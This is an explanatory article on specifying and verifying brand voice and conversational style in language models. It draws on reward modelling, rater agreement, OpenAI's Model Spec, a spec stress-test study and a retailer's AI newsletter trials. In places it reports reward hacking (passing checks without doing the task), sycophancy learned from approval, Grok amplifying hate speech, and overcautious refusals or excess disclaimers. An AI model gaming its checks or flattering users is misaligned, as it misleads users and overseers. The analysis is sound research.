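# Why brand voice and conversational style are hard to specify and verify for language models

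## Specifying and verifying a tone of voice

A brand voice is the recognisable way an organisation writes, whatever the subject and whoever is writing. The idea comes from marketing. It now matters to AI developers because companies use language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) to answer customers and draft newsletters, and they want the text to sound like the company. Other companies have no brand guide and just want a model that is warm, concise or pleasant to talk to. These are all style objectives, which are aims for how a text sounds to its reader.

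A style objective differs from a checkable task, such as a sum or a program with tests, whose output a fixed procedure can mark right or wrong. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits many of the recent gains in language models to training on checkable tasks, where a mechanical check determines the reward. Developers who want the same for a brand voice must first specify it in words, examples or scores that other people can apply. They must also verify it, which means establishing whether a given piece of text has that voice. And they can succeed at either without succeeding at the other. A veteran copywriter may spot an off-brand sentence at once but be unable to state the rule it breaks. A company may also publish rules that everybody understands but that nobody can apply without reading every reply.

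### What companies mean by a voice

Style guides usually separate voice from tone. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Voice and tone*, part of the US government agency's writing guidance, defines voice as an organisation's personality, which a reader can recognise without a byline, and tone as the attitude of a particular piece. *Voice and Tone*, from the email-marketing company Mailchimp, makes the same distinction and ties tone to the reader's emotional state, so a frightened customer should be addressed differently from a laughing one. A writer who follows this advice has to keep the voice steady while varying the tone according to a guess about how the reader feels.

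The guides mix different kinds of instruction. Mailchimp's *Content Style Guide* sums up the company's voice in four adjectives (human, familiar, friendly and straightforward) and also requires the serial comma. A short program can find most missing commas, but it can't detect a lack of friendliness. *Voice and tone*, from the British energy supplier OVO, uses contrasts such as "Conversational not chatty" and "Concise not curt" to make its adjectives more precise. These contrasts help by warning writers against the most likely mistake, but two people can both accept "concise not curt" and still disagree about whether a particular four-line email is curt.

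Linguists can describe tone of voice in finer detail. In *Brand Tone of Voice*, Delin examined how texts from the bank HSBC and the phone company Orange refer to people and things from sentence to sentence, who performs the actions, what the writer takes for granted and how informal the grammar is. An analyst can point to such features in a text, but that doesn't show that customers will hear them as the brand. Research on conversation gives some reason to expect that customers will differ in what they hear.

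Conversational style, in linguistics, means the features of language that mark how a person takes part in talk. Tannen (2005), in *Conversational Style*, analysed two and a half hours of conversation among six people at a Thanksgiving dinner. Three of them, all of New York Jewish background, would talk along with another speaker to show enthusiasm. People who shared the habit responded well to it, but the others took it for interruption. Business researchers have included the listener's perception in the definition of style itself. Liebrecht, Tsaousi and van Hooijdonk (2021), in *Linguistic elements of conversational human voice in online brand communication*, start from the communication scholar Tom Kelleher's account of "conversational human voice" as an engaging and natural style of organisational communication "as perceived by an organization's publics". On that definition, nobody can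 establish whether a message has the quality by inspecting the message alone, because the answer depends on who reads it.

### A bank's reply about a late card

Take a bank whose customer writes that a new card was due last week and has not come. The bank wants a language model to draft the answer. Its managers set three rules that a program can check: the reply must have fewer than 80 words, it must contain the customer's reference number, 40718, and it must have no exclamation mark. The model produces a stiff reply:

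> We refer to your enquiry, reference 40718. Our records indicate that dispatch of the card occurred on 3 June and that delivery has exceeded the standard timescale. A replacement has been issued today and should be received by Friday. In the interim, customers may utilise the digital card within the application. We would like to apologise for any inconvenience.

It also produces a plain one:

> We're sorry your card hasn't arrived. We posted it on 3 June, so it should be with you by now. We've sent a new one today, and it should reach you by Friday. Until then you can pay with the card in your app. Your reference is 40718.

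Both replies pass all three rules, at 59 and 48 words, and give the customer the same facts. Suppose the bank's voice guide resembles the *Writing Principles* that Monzo, a British app-based bank, publishes for its staff. Monzo asks staff to write "We're sorry" instead of "We'd like to apologise", and to say it only once. It also asks them to choose normal words over formal ones and to use the active voice, especially when the news is bad. It allows no jokes in customer service. By that standard, only the plain reply sounds like the bank.

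Rules that ban "utilise" and "we would like to apologise" and require "sorry" exactly once would catch the stiff reply but miss similar ones. A model could write "customers have access to digital card functionality" without breaking any of them. Requiring "sorry" would also be wrong in some cases. Monzo tells its staff to apologise when the bank has done something wrong, but not when it only has unwelcome news to give, because the apology can then seem insincere. If the bank posted the card on time and the postal service lost it, two sensible employees could disagree about whether the bank owes an apology, and counting the word "sorry" would not resolve the disagreement. Monzo acknowledges that its guide leaves "room for a little interpretation".

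### From examples to a reward

The easiest way to use such a guide is to paste it into the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes. Changing the model itself takes training. Two books, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), present the usual training stages in the same order.

Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text from a huge body of writing. They then apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. For the bank, the examples might be several hundred questions about cards, each with a reply written by its best staff. Nobody has to define the voice at this stage, because the model can learn much of it from the examples. But a set of good replies does not show which of two new replies is better, and customers will ask things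 that the examples do not cover.

Reinforcement learning takes over here. The model writes answers of its own, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the reward signal: the number that training increases. Paying people to score every answer would cost too much, so developers collect a limited set of human choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes this as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. If people preferred reply $y$ to reply $y'$ for a request $x$, the standard method adjusts the reward model $r$ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

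$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that people prefer $y$. If the bank's raters preferred the plain reply, and the reward model scores the plain reply 2 and the stiff reply 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss rises to 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this loss over thousands of pairs, which brings its scores into line with people's choices.

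The reward has to be a number because of the arithmetic that follows. Training changes the model's internal settings, $\theta$, in a direction known as the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes reply $y$ to request $x$. The last term is the change in settings that would make that reply more likely, multiplied by the reward. In practice, developers usually subtract an average from each reward first. If the model writes four late-card replies that score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the multipliers are +0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. Training then makes the best reply more likely and the two weakest less likely.

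Training can't use a comment like "Warm, but it buries the delivery date" as a multiplier, so somebody has to convert it into a number, which loses the reasons behind it. A friendly reply that omits the date and a cold reply that gives it may both score 0.6, in which case training treats them the same way.

The number may come from a program that applies rules, a reward model, or a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output (papers also say "verifier" or "LLM-as-a-judge"). A judge often uses a rubric, a checklist of written and often weighted criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of rubric feedback as the reward.

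### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions for verifiability, and a sum and the bank's reply meet them to very different degrees.

| Wei's condition | The sum 4,817 + 2,396 | The bank's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, 7,213 | No; staff and customers differ |
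| Fast to verify: a few seconds per solution | Yes | Slower for a person, seconds for a model judge |
| Scalable: many solutions at the same time | Yes | Only with a model judge |
| Low noise: the verdict follows quality closely | Yes | Uncertain; it depends on the judge |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | No, but averaging over many sums gives a graded score | A judge can rank replies, in an order others may dispute |

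A model judge is appealing because it can grade many responses quickly. But it doesn't make people agree on what the bank sounds like, and without that agreement it is hard to tell how noisy the judge's scores are.

Wei notes that checking the addition of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, unless the checker already has the answer. Much of what makes a task easy to verify is preparation, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or a thorough set of tests for a programming exercise. The bank can also prepare by collecting examples of good replies, but these make a poor answer key because an excellent new reply may not resemble any of them.

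Wei's evidence for the law is that most benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because the sample then contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The mechanism is more convincing. When scores are quick and reliable, training can take many steps and the model can learn a lot from each. The law also describes only how easy it is to train a model on a task, so a model may well acquire a passable bank voice from examples and a good system prompt. The difficulty comes when the bank wants to improve the model further and needs a score it can trust to guide that training.

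### Checkable tasks have gaps too

The two sorts of task are less distinct than the table suggests. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built from 25 types of "verifiable instructions", such as word limits and required keywords. It left out instructions like "write with a funny tone" because the standard for judging them is unclear. Even verifiable instructions can be hard to check. A model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" might print the sentence in bold, and the formatting marks would make a literal comparison fail. IFEval therefore includes a looser check that ignores such marks and can skip an answer's first or last line. Under this check, the share of prompts where GPT-4 followed every instruction rose from 76.89% to 79.30%. But the looser check can also wrongly pass an answer,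 since deleting a line can bring an overlong one under its limit. The bank's 80-word rule needs similar small decisions, such as whether the signature counts.

A perfect checker does not guarantee a clear specification either. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for answers of an exact length and changed only the phrasing of the request. The models complied 54.9% of the time when told to answer "using exactly N words", but only 33.8% when told to avoid "any number of words other than N". Human readers largely agreed on what the instructions required. Moving the number to the end of a positively worded instruction also lowered compliance by 18 points, so the word "avoid" does not fully explain the drop.

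Models can also pass a check without doing the task. Wei's condition for code is that the tests have "ample coverage". If the tests for a sorting program try only three lists, a program that stores the three answers passes without sorting anything. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports a milder version of this problem, in which most models had overfitted to a small set of checkable constraints and had difficulty applying the skill to unfamiliar ones. A sum is therefore much easier to verify than a brand voice, but the difference is one of degree. Wolfe regards mechanical checks as harder to exploit than learned reward models, which seems right for the bank's rules. A model can meet a word limit only by keeping its answer short enough, but it may find many ways to score well on warmth without being warm.

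Developers can combine code checks with a model judge. *VerIF* (2025) describes using both to reward a model during training on instructions about length, keywords, format, content and style. The model scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 76.2% without the code checks and 74.7% without the judge. The judge mattered far more on CFBench, a broader test of whether models respect constraints, where the score was 72.0% with both, 73.0% without the code checks and 59.0% without the judge. Code checks alone missed much of what the broader test covers, so the quality of the judge matters.

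### Two raters and a hundred replies

The usual way to find out whether people share a standard is to measure rater agreement, which is how often they give the same verdict when they judge the same texts separately. Suppose two of the bank's employees read 100 replies and each calls 60 of them on-brand. They agree on 70 replies, of which both approve 45 and both reject 25. Of the other 30, each employee approves 15 that the other rejects.

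Agreement of 70% sounds respectable, but some of it would occur by luck. If each employee said yes to 60% of replies at random, both would say yes with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both would say no with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.52. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually achieve:

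$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = \frac{0.18}{0.48} \approx 0.38$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$ and the chance agreement is $p_e$. A kappa of 1 means that the raters always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would predict. One common scale labels anything from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", though its cut-offs are a convention not based on evidence. Correcting for chance can make kappa much lower than the observed agreement. If each employee approved 95 of 100 replies, chance agreement would be 0.905, so an observed agreement of 0.91 would yield a kappa of only about 0.05.

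The 30 disputed replies cause problems in training. A reward model trained on one employee's verdicts would give high scores to replies that the other rejects. Averaging the two verdicts gives every disputed reply the same middling score, which provides no basis for ranking them. More raters would make the average more stable, but it would then reflect the group's typical opinion, which may not match any rater's idea of the bank's voice. A low kappa also does not show why the employees disagreed. They may have been careless, or they may hold firm and different views on whether a bank should apologise for the post.

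### What the score measures

High agreement between raters does not establish construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose the bank, unhappy with a kappa of 0.38, coaches its employees to mark a reply on-brand whenever it contains "sorry" and a contraction. Kappa would rise towards 1, but the employees would be checking for two features rather than judging brand voice.

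Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists face when studying ideology or democracy. Such concepts are abstract, contested and not directly observable. The paper adapts a framework with four levels. For the bank, the background concept is everything that people there might mean by "sounds like us". The systematised concept narrows this to an explicit definition based on observable features. For instance, the definition could require a reply to open with what the customer needs to know, admit fault where there is fault, and use words that staff would say aloud. The measurement instrument applies this definition through instructions to raters or a model judge, and the measurements are the resulting scores.

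Specifying a voice mostly means turning the background concept into a definition, and verifying it means building and applying the instrument. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often skip from the broad idea to the instrument. The bank would do this if it asked a model judge to rate "how on-brand" a reply is from 1 to 10. The scores would then rest on an unwritten definition that the customer-service team had no chance to dispute. The framework also lists useful ways to challenge a score. The bank could compare the judge's scores with those of a trusted panel (convergent validity), check that they don't just measure length or politeness (discriminant validity), or see whether low-scoring replies lead to more follow-up complaints (predictive validity).

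The paper is a position paper with a worked example about text that demeans social groups. It does not test whether teams that adopt the framework get better measurements. Wallach and colleagues also apply the same criticism to benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, where a program can mark each answer but people still dispute what "reasoning" is and how much of it the marks capture.

Liebrecht and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of conversational human voice in brand communication and found that researchers had implemented it in many ways, from a named employee with a photograph to smileys and drawn-out words like "soooo". They then had 137 people read customer-service messages in Dutch, some plain and some with added features, and rate how personal, informal and detached each one seemed. The three ratings should have been closely related if they measured one quality. But Cronbach's alpha,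 a measure of consistency that reaches 1 for a perfect match, was only 0.51, and the researchers analysed the ratings separately. A greeting by name raised the "personal" rating from 3.14 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale. Shortened words, which style guides often treat as friendly, made no significant difference to any of the three ratings. The study tested shortenings like "info", so the result does not transfer directly to "we're" in English, but a bank that rewarded short forms because a style guide recommended them would be guessing at their effect.

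Word counts, raters' verdicts and judges' scores are all proxies for the bank's voice, meaning measurable stand-ins for the quality the bank wants. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without improving the quality it stands for, or while making that quality worse. Researchers have measured it in training on checklists. The bank's three rules allow a crude version, because the reply "Card late. New one Friday. 40718." earns full marks. Rewards based on people's approval can lead to sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or of their own interests. A model that learned from grateful customers might tell every caller that the bank was entirely to blame.

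Even a well-founded proxy can fail under this pressure. In the Dutch experiment, the message with all nine added features got the highest ratings, including 6.28 for "personal". The researchers sensibly advise brands to use several of these features. But they measured how people perceived a message, and earlier studies disagree on whether that perception improves people's opinion of the brand. Training a model on the ratings alone would reward it for using all nine features every time. The customer without a card would then get a reply that opened with "Aw", included an emoji and ended by wishing them a nice day.

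## A written standard for conversational style: OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faces the bank's problem on a larger scale. Many people who open ChatGPT give it no instructions about style, so it needs a default manner that suits questions about homework, grief and taxes. Since May 2024 OpenAI has set out that default in the Model Spec, a public document about how it wants its models to behave. It also covers safety, honesty and whose instructions take priority. After a major update in February 2025, the Model Spec had two sections on manner. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), "Be approachable" sets a default conversational style that is warm, empathetic and helpful, and "Use appropriate style" covers formatting and delivery.

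### The rules of February 2025

By default, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to sound "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend". Its replies should be polite enough for the user to show to a coworker, a teacher or a doctor. But the right tone also depends on how the user writes. If a user writes "Hello.", the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" complies, and "Yo! What's up?" with a grinning emoji is a violation. If the user writes "yooooooooo", OpenAI reverses both verdicts, so a program would need the user's message as well as the reply to grade it. Both examples are extreme and don't show how the model should answer someone who starts with "hey there".

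Even the rule on refusals, which looks easier to check, depends partly on word choice. A refusal should usually take one sentence, with a brief apology and a brief statement that the model can't help. "Sorry, I can't do that" complies, but "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" does not, because a user might hear "won't engage" as judgemental. A program that checked only for a single sentence and a single apology would pass both.

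OpenAI lists conflicting considerations for the length of a response. The model should be thorough and informative, and should prefer a complete email to a fragment that the user has to finish. It should also leave out redundant text, which wastes users' time and the money of developers, who generally pay by the length of the output. OpenAI doesn't specify how to weigh these aims against each other, so two raters could reach opposite verdicts on the same 400-word answer and each find support in the same section.

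Some of the examples contain more guidance than the rules they illustrate. OpenAI tells the model to avoid condescension, and gives the example of a user who says that Massachusetts is their favourite state. A reply breaks the rule if it points out that Massachusetts is technically a commonwealth, but also if it cheerfully calls it "a great commonwealth", since the user may notice the silent correction. Hardly anyone could have worked out the second case from the word "condescending". In another example, a user struggles to draw faces. "I bet you're better than you think" fails because it is too optimistic to be useful, while a longer reply that admits faces are hard and suggests exercises complies. A judge looking for warm phrases would miss that the kinder-sounding reply is the worse one by this standard.

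OpenAI also attaches an authority level to each rule. A "guideline", such as the professional tone, applies unless the user's tone or subject suggests something else. A "user-level" rule, such as the one on empathy, applies unless an explicit instruction overrides it. A bank that built its customer service on the model could override either kind in its system prompt, but would then have to write its own standard.

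### Tone instructions that changed more than tone

A chatbot that harmlessly matches the tone of a user who writes "yooooooooo" can do harm by matching the tone of a user who is posting abuse. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. A few days later, xAI published an account tracing the posts to a few lines that had been active in Grok's system prompt for about 16 hours. The lines were instructions to be blunt and unafraid of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. By xAI's account, they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

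xAI made this diagnosis itself, and reported that it removed and varied lines to find the ones responsible. The diagnosis is plausible because a model receives its instructions about tone and content as one text, so a line about tone can also affect content. Much of the wording would look ordinary in a brand guide. OpenAI also sets tone through system prompts, as it did for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, but its Model Spec ranks safety rules above any request about style.

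### From document to training and tests

Publishing a style standard does not by itself give a model that style. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people rather than models. Staff use the Spec as a target for training and a reference for tests, and usually aim to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of current models. The article does not give a training recipe, but it explains that instruction-following, safety limits and personality often need different techniques.

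OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a new version or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. No training process covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. For the "Hello" rule, a model might learn to copy the user's typing style when OpenAI wanted it to notice the user's mood. The two habits would look identical until a user's typing style didn't match their mood, as when an upset customer types "hiiii".

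To track the gap, OpenAI released a set of tests, Model Spec Evals, with the March account. The tests cover as many of the document's assertions as possible, with a few scenarios for each. Scores have risen with successive models, which OpenAI attributes mainly to real improvement and slightly to older models being unfairly graded against newer policies. OpenAI tests personality and style separately.

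The account also offers a useful standard for a rule, which is that one reader should be able to take a realistic request and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. This requires raters to agree, except on borderline cases. For style, OpenAI relies heavily on examples to meet the standard, because tone "can be difficult to convey in prose". OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and that they largely agreed with the Spec. Such support is weaker evidence that the Spec meets the standard, because people can agree that a model should be empathetic and still disagree about a particular reply to a grieving son.

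### Testing whether judges read the rules alike

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), several of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how far a specification settles actual cases. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three language models write requests in which serving one value would mean neglecting the other. In one request, a manager wants a punchy paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. They also generated versions in which the user leaned strongly towards one of the two values. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a varied set of about 300,000.

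Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI. For each request, the researchers had one of the twelve, Claude 4 Opus, write a scale of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and then used that scale to score all twelve answers. The researchers measured disagreement on a request $x$ as the larger of two standard deviations:

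$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{STD}\big(r_1^{v}, \dots, r_{12}^{v}\big)$$

Here $r_i^{v}$ is the score of model $i$'s answer on value $v$. If six models score 5 on a value and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which was the researchers' threshold for high disagreement. Over 70,000 scenarios showed substantial divergence across most of the models, and in over 220,000 at least one pair of models differed significantly. Because the researchers designed the requests to force a choice, these figures do not measure how often models diverge in everyday use. Models from different companies also follow different standards, so their disagreement may not mean that any one document is faulty.

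The comparison among OpenAI's five models is more informative, since OpenAI trains them all towards the same Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues gave three model judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the full document and asked whether each answer complied. By majority vote of the judges, all five models passed in 76.1% of a random sample of scenarios, but in only 17.9% of scenarios where the models had disagreed strongly with one another. The share of scenarios in which none of the five passed rose from 1.1% to 5.1%. The researchers read some of these cases and found conflicting rules, such as the instruction to assume good intentions and the safety limits on what a model may explain.

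The judges often disagreed. Over 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.42, slightly above the 0.38 for the bank's two employees.

In one dispute about style, a user asked the model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, to make it relatable to friends, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the refusal under a principle that lets the model push back politely when a request runs against the user's interests, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it under another principle in the same document, the user's right to have their own material transformed. In another case, about how banks assess loans, o3 failed an answer for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice,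 while Claude 4 Sonnet found nothing wrong. The February 2025 style section warns against excessive disclaimers, so a writer trying to satisfy both sections would have to guess how many are excessive.

A kappa of 0.42 could reflect the judges' weaknesses as well as the document's wording. Zhang and colleagues checked the disputes and concluded that most came from different readings of the principles rather than carelessness. Whatever the cause, a model trained with o3 as its judge would learn a somewhat different version of the Model Spec than one trained with Claude as its judge.

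Unanimous verdicts could also hide differences in quality. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused, and the judges passed them all. The researchers considered the fuller answers better, but training on those verdicts would treat both kinds the same. The February rule on one-sentence refusals would, if anything, favour the bare refusals, although OpenAI allowed exceptions in risky situations.

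### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from the Model Spec and reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the general reason for the change is that as models become smarter and take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

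According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI holds that the style of a reply should follow each user's preferences, which vary with language, culture and personality. The evidence of those preferences is what users say and the context they provide. On this view, the "Hello" example was a guess about what most people would like rather than a fact about good style, and a model that knows more about the person can make a better guess.

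OpenAI had already written in its March account that some rules exist only because earlier models were not clever enough to work out the right behaviour from general principles. Its example was the advice to show the working on hard problems before stating an answer, which newer models learn to do through reinforcement learning without being told. But that habit helps models reach correct answers, which a program can often check. There is no comparable check for whether a model sounds like a colleague rather than a close friend, so the example gives little reason to expect models to learn good style the same way.

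In the same account, OpenAI also argued against replacing the document with a goal like "be helpful and safe". It reasoned that intelligence can often substitute for detailed rules in mathematics but doesn't settle which trade-offs to make, and that people need a written rule if they are to argue about it. The October revision doesn't abandon that position. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that stronger defaults remain, including objectivity. OpenAI seems to have decided that style can properly vary between users but objectivity can't.

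The line between style and character is open to dispute. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI removed kindness, curiosity and love of humanity along with its advice on style. He regards those three traits as matters of character and would have given them more weight. The February 2025 text partly supports him, since OpenAI had labelled "Be kind" a user-level rule and the professional tone only a guideline.

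Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* says the October revision echoes Anthropic's approach, but Mowshowitz thinks the two have moved further apart, because OpenAI's five values are still principles of action. Anthropic instead describes a character in the constitution it published in January 2026, with traits such as curiosity, warmth, playful wit and directness. It expects Claude to adapt its tone to the setting while its character stays the same, much as Mailchimp distinguishes a steady voice from a varying tone. The description covers situations that no list of rules could anticipate, but it gives a tester little to apply to a single reply. Many good answers about a late bank card contain no wit, so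 a tester would need a large sample of conversations to show that Claude lacked it.

OpenAI's revision creates a similar difficulty. With the February 2025 text, a tester could check "Yo! What's up?" against a published example and count the apologies in a reply. That text also contradicted itself on length and didn't cover the user who says "hey there". The October approach covers that user, but the tester now has to know who they are, what they have written before and what they would like. Raters without that information have no shared standard for grading replies. The loss is smaller than it sounds, because three judges often disagreed with each other even when they had the more detailed rules, but it affects the style rules that were easiest to check.

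OpenAI has reason to be wary of relying on users to judge whether a reply suits them, because in April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flattering. The revised Spec therefore limits what the model may infer from a person's preferences. In one of its examples, which Mowshowitz reproduces, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer reports what supporters and critics say, while the bad one slants the news to suit a Democrat. The user never asked for that slant but might well have enjoyed it.

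## A wine retailer's newsletter judged by its sales

A company can judge its sales writing by what customers buy, without asking anyone how the text sounds. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, and Ariel Xu, a doctoral student there, did this with Wine Access, an online wine retailer that emails about 27,000 subscribers twice a day. Each email promotes one wine. The company employed three writers, each costing $125,000 a year. According to Chicago Booth Review's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department*, the writers spent roughly three hours on each email of 200 to 600 words.

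In the slide deck *Marketing Analytics in the Age of AI*, Dubé (2025) asks whether a language model can capture the writer's "voice". Between January 2024 and March 2025, Dubé and Xu ran three trials that randomly assigned customers to receive emails from the writers, a model, or a model with human editing.

### From old newsletters to a simple prompt

In December 2023 Dubé found ordinary ChatGPT "terrible" at the job. It used clichés and bad grammar, and it made things up, so the researchers built their own model. They collected the high-revenue newsletters of the previous five years and the material the writers had worked from, such as expert reviews and scores. There were too few newsletters to train a model, so the researchers used GPT-4 to generate synthetic ones from the same kind of material. They then fine-tuned a Mistral model, which outsiders can download and retrain, on the real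 and synthetic newsletters.

Other researchers have similarly fine-tuned models on an author's books, but Dubé and Xu chose their examples by revenue. A newsletter may have earned a lot because the wine was a bargain, and one that matched the house style perfectly would have been left out if the wine was dull. The synthetic examples may have taught the model some of GPT-4's habits as well as the writers'.

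A year later, the researchers went back to ready-made models and found that Claude worked best. For the third trial, they gave it a simple prompt and the same facts about each wine that the writers had, without training it on the old newsletters.

### The three trials

The table compares each trial's projected yearly profit with that of the writers' emails. The figures come from Dubé's slides, and the January 2024 differences are calculated from the totals there.

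| | January 2024 | Autumn 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15–28 January | 30 September–13 October | 23 February–9 March |
| Model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Claude, simple prompt |
| Customers per email group | 9,000 | About 8,270 | About 7,990 |
| Customers sent no email | 500 | None | None |
| Gross profit, AI emails | −$196,000 | −$254,000 | +$278,000 |
| Gross profit, AI emails edited by people | −$393,000 | +$46,000 | +$315,000 |
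| Profit after writing costs, AI emails | +$178,000 | +$120,000 | +$652,000 |
| Profit after writing costs, edited AI emails | −$144,000 | +$295,000 | +$564,000 |

The edited emails earned the least of the three kinds in the first trial, though Dubé had expected them to win. Writers edited the emails in that trial. The marketing team edited them in the next two, where the edited emails did better than the writers' own.

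Chicago Booth Review says every trial had a group that received no newsletter, but the trial registrations list one only for the first. Dubé and Xu (2023) planned a no-email group of 500 for that trial in *LLMs and e-mail marketing*. They listed only the three email groups for the second trial in *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study* (Dubé and Xu, 2024) and for the third in *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II* (Dubé and Xu, 2025). Within these trials, the finding that the newsletter roughly doubles profits therefore rests on a comparison with 500 people in January 2024.

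The registrations also differ in how much they protect against choosing an analysis after seeing the data. Dubé and Xu registered the first trial in December 2023, before it began. They registered the second 11 days after it started and the third with three days left. They registered the second as a 20-day trial, but the slides report 14 days. All three registrations list purchases and profits as the main outcomes, and none includes a measure of voice.

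### Similar sales and equal sales

Dubé writes of the first trial in his slides that "we fail to reject that AI is equivalent to Human". Such a test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data would be surprising if that were true. When the data are noisy, the test can miss a real difference. If the margin of error on the yearly projection were $400,000 either way, the January result would be compatible with AI emails earning anywhere from $596,000 less than the writers' to $204,000 more. To demonstrate equivalence, the researchers would have had to name in advance the largest difference they would ignore, and then show that the whole range fell within it.

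In the first registration, the researchers calculated how many customers they needed to detect the effect of an email compared with no email, using past profits of $8.11 and $5.46 per customer. The January gap between the AI and the writers was about 28 cents per customer per fortnight, about a tenth of the $2.65 difference between those figures. The researchers put all their remaining customers into the email groups, which made smaller gaps between those groups easier to detect, but they didn't state in the registration how small a gap the trial could detect.

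For the later trials, Dubé and Xu used a business rule that Wine Access should keep its writers only if their emails earned at least $0.5328 more per customer every two weeks than the AI's. Over 27,000 customers and 26 fortnights, that is about $374,000, the amount the company would save by replacing three salaries with a cheap AI licence. In autumn 2024 the AI emails earned about 36 cents less per customer. This was within the threshold, so under the rule the company should choose the AI. That is a reasonable way to run a newsletter, but it allows a model to win with worse copy if it saves enough money.

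The savings may also be smaller than assumed in the slides. Chicago Booth Review gives a later estimate that the fine-tuned model would cut writing costs by about 90%, which would reduce its autumn advantage from $120,000 to about $83,000. The model also earned less gross profit than the writers in both of its trials, by similar amounts, which is weak evidence that it sold slightly less wine.

Claude did better. Chicago Booth Review reports that it significantly beat the writers on the wines featured in the newsletters, with projected yearly profits of about $5.5 million against $5 million. The slides show a gap of only $278,000. Their figures may include everything customers bought, as they evidently do for the first trial, where even people who received no newsletter generated profit. If so, some of Claude's gain on the featured wines may have replaced profit from other wines.

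### How much of a sale is voice?

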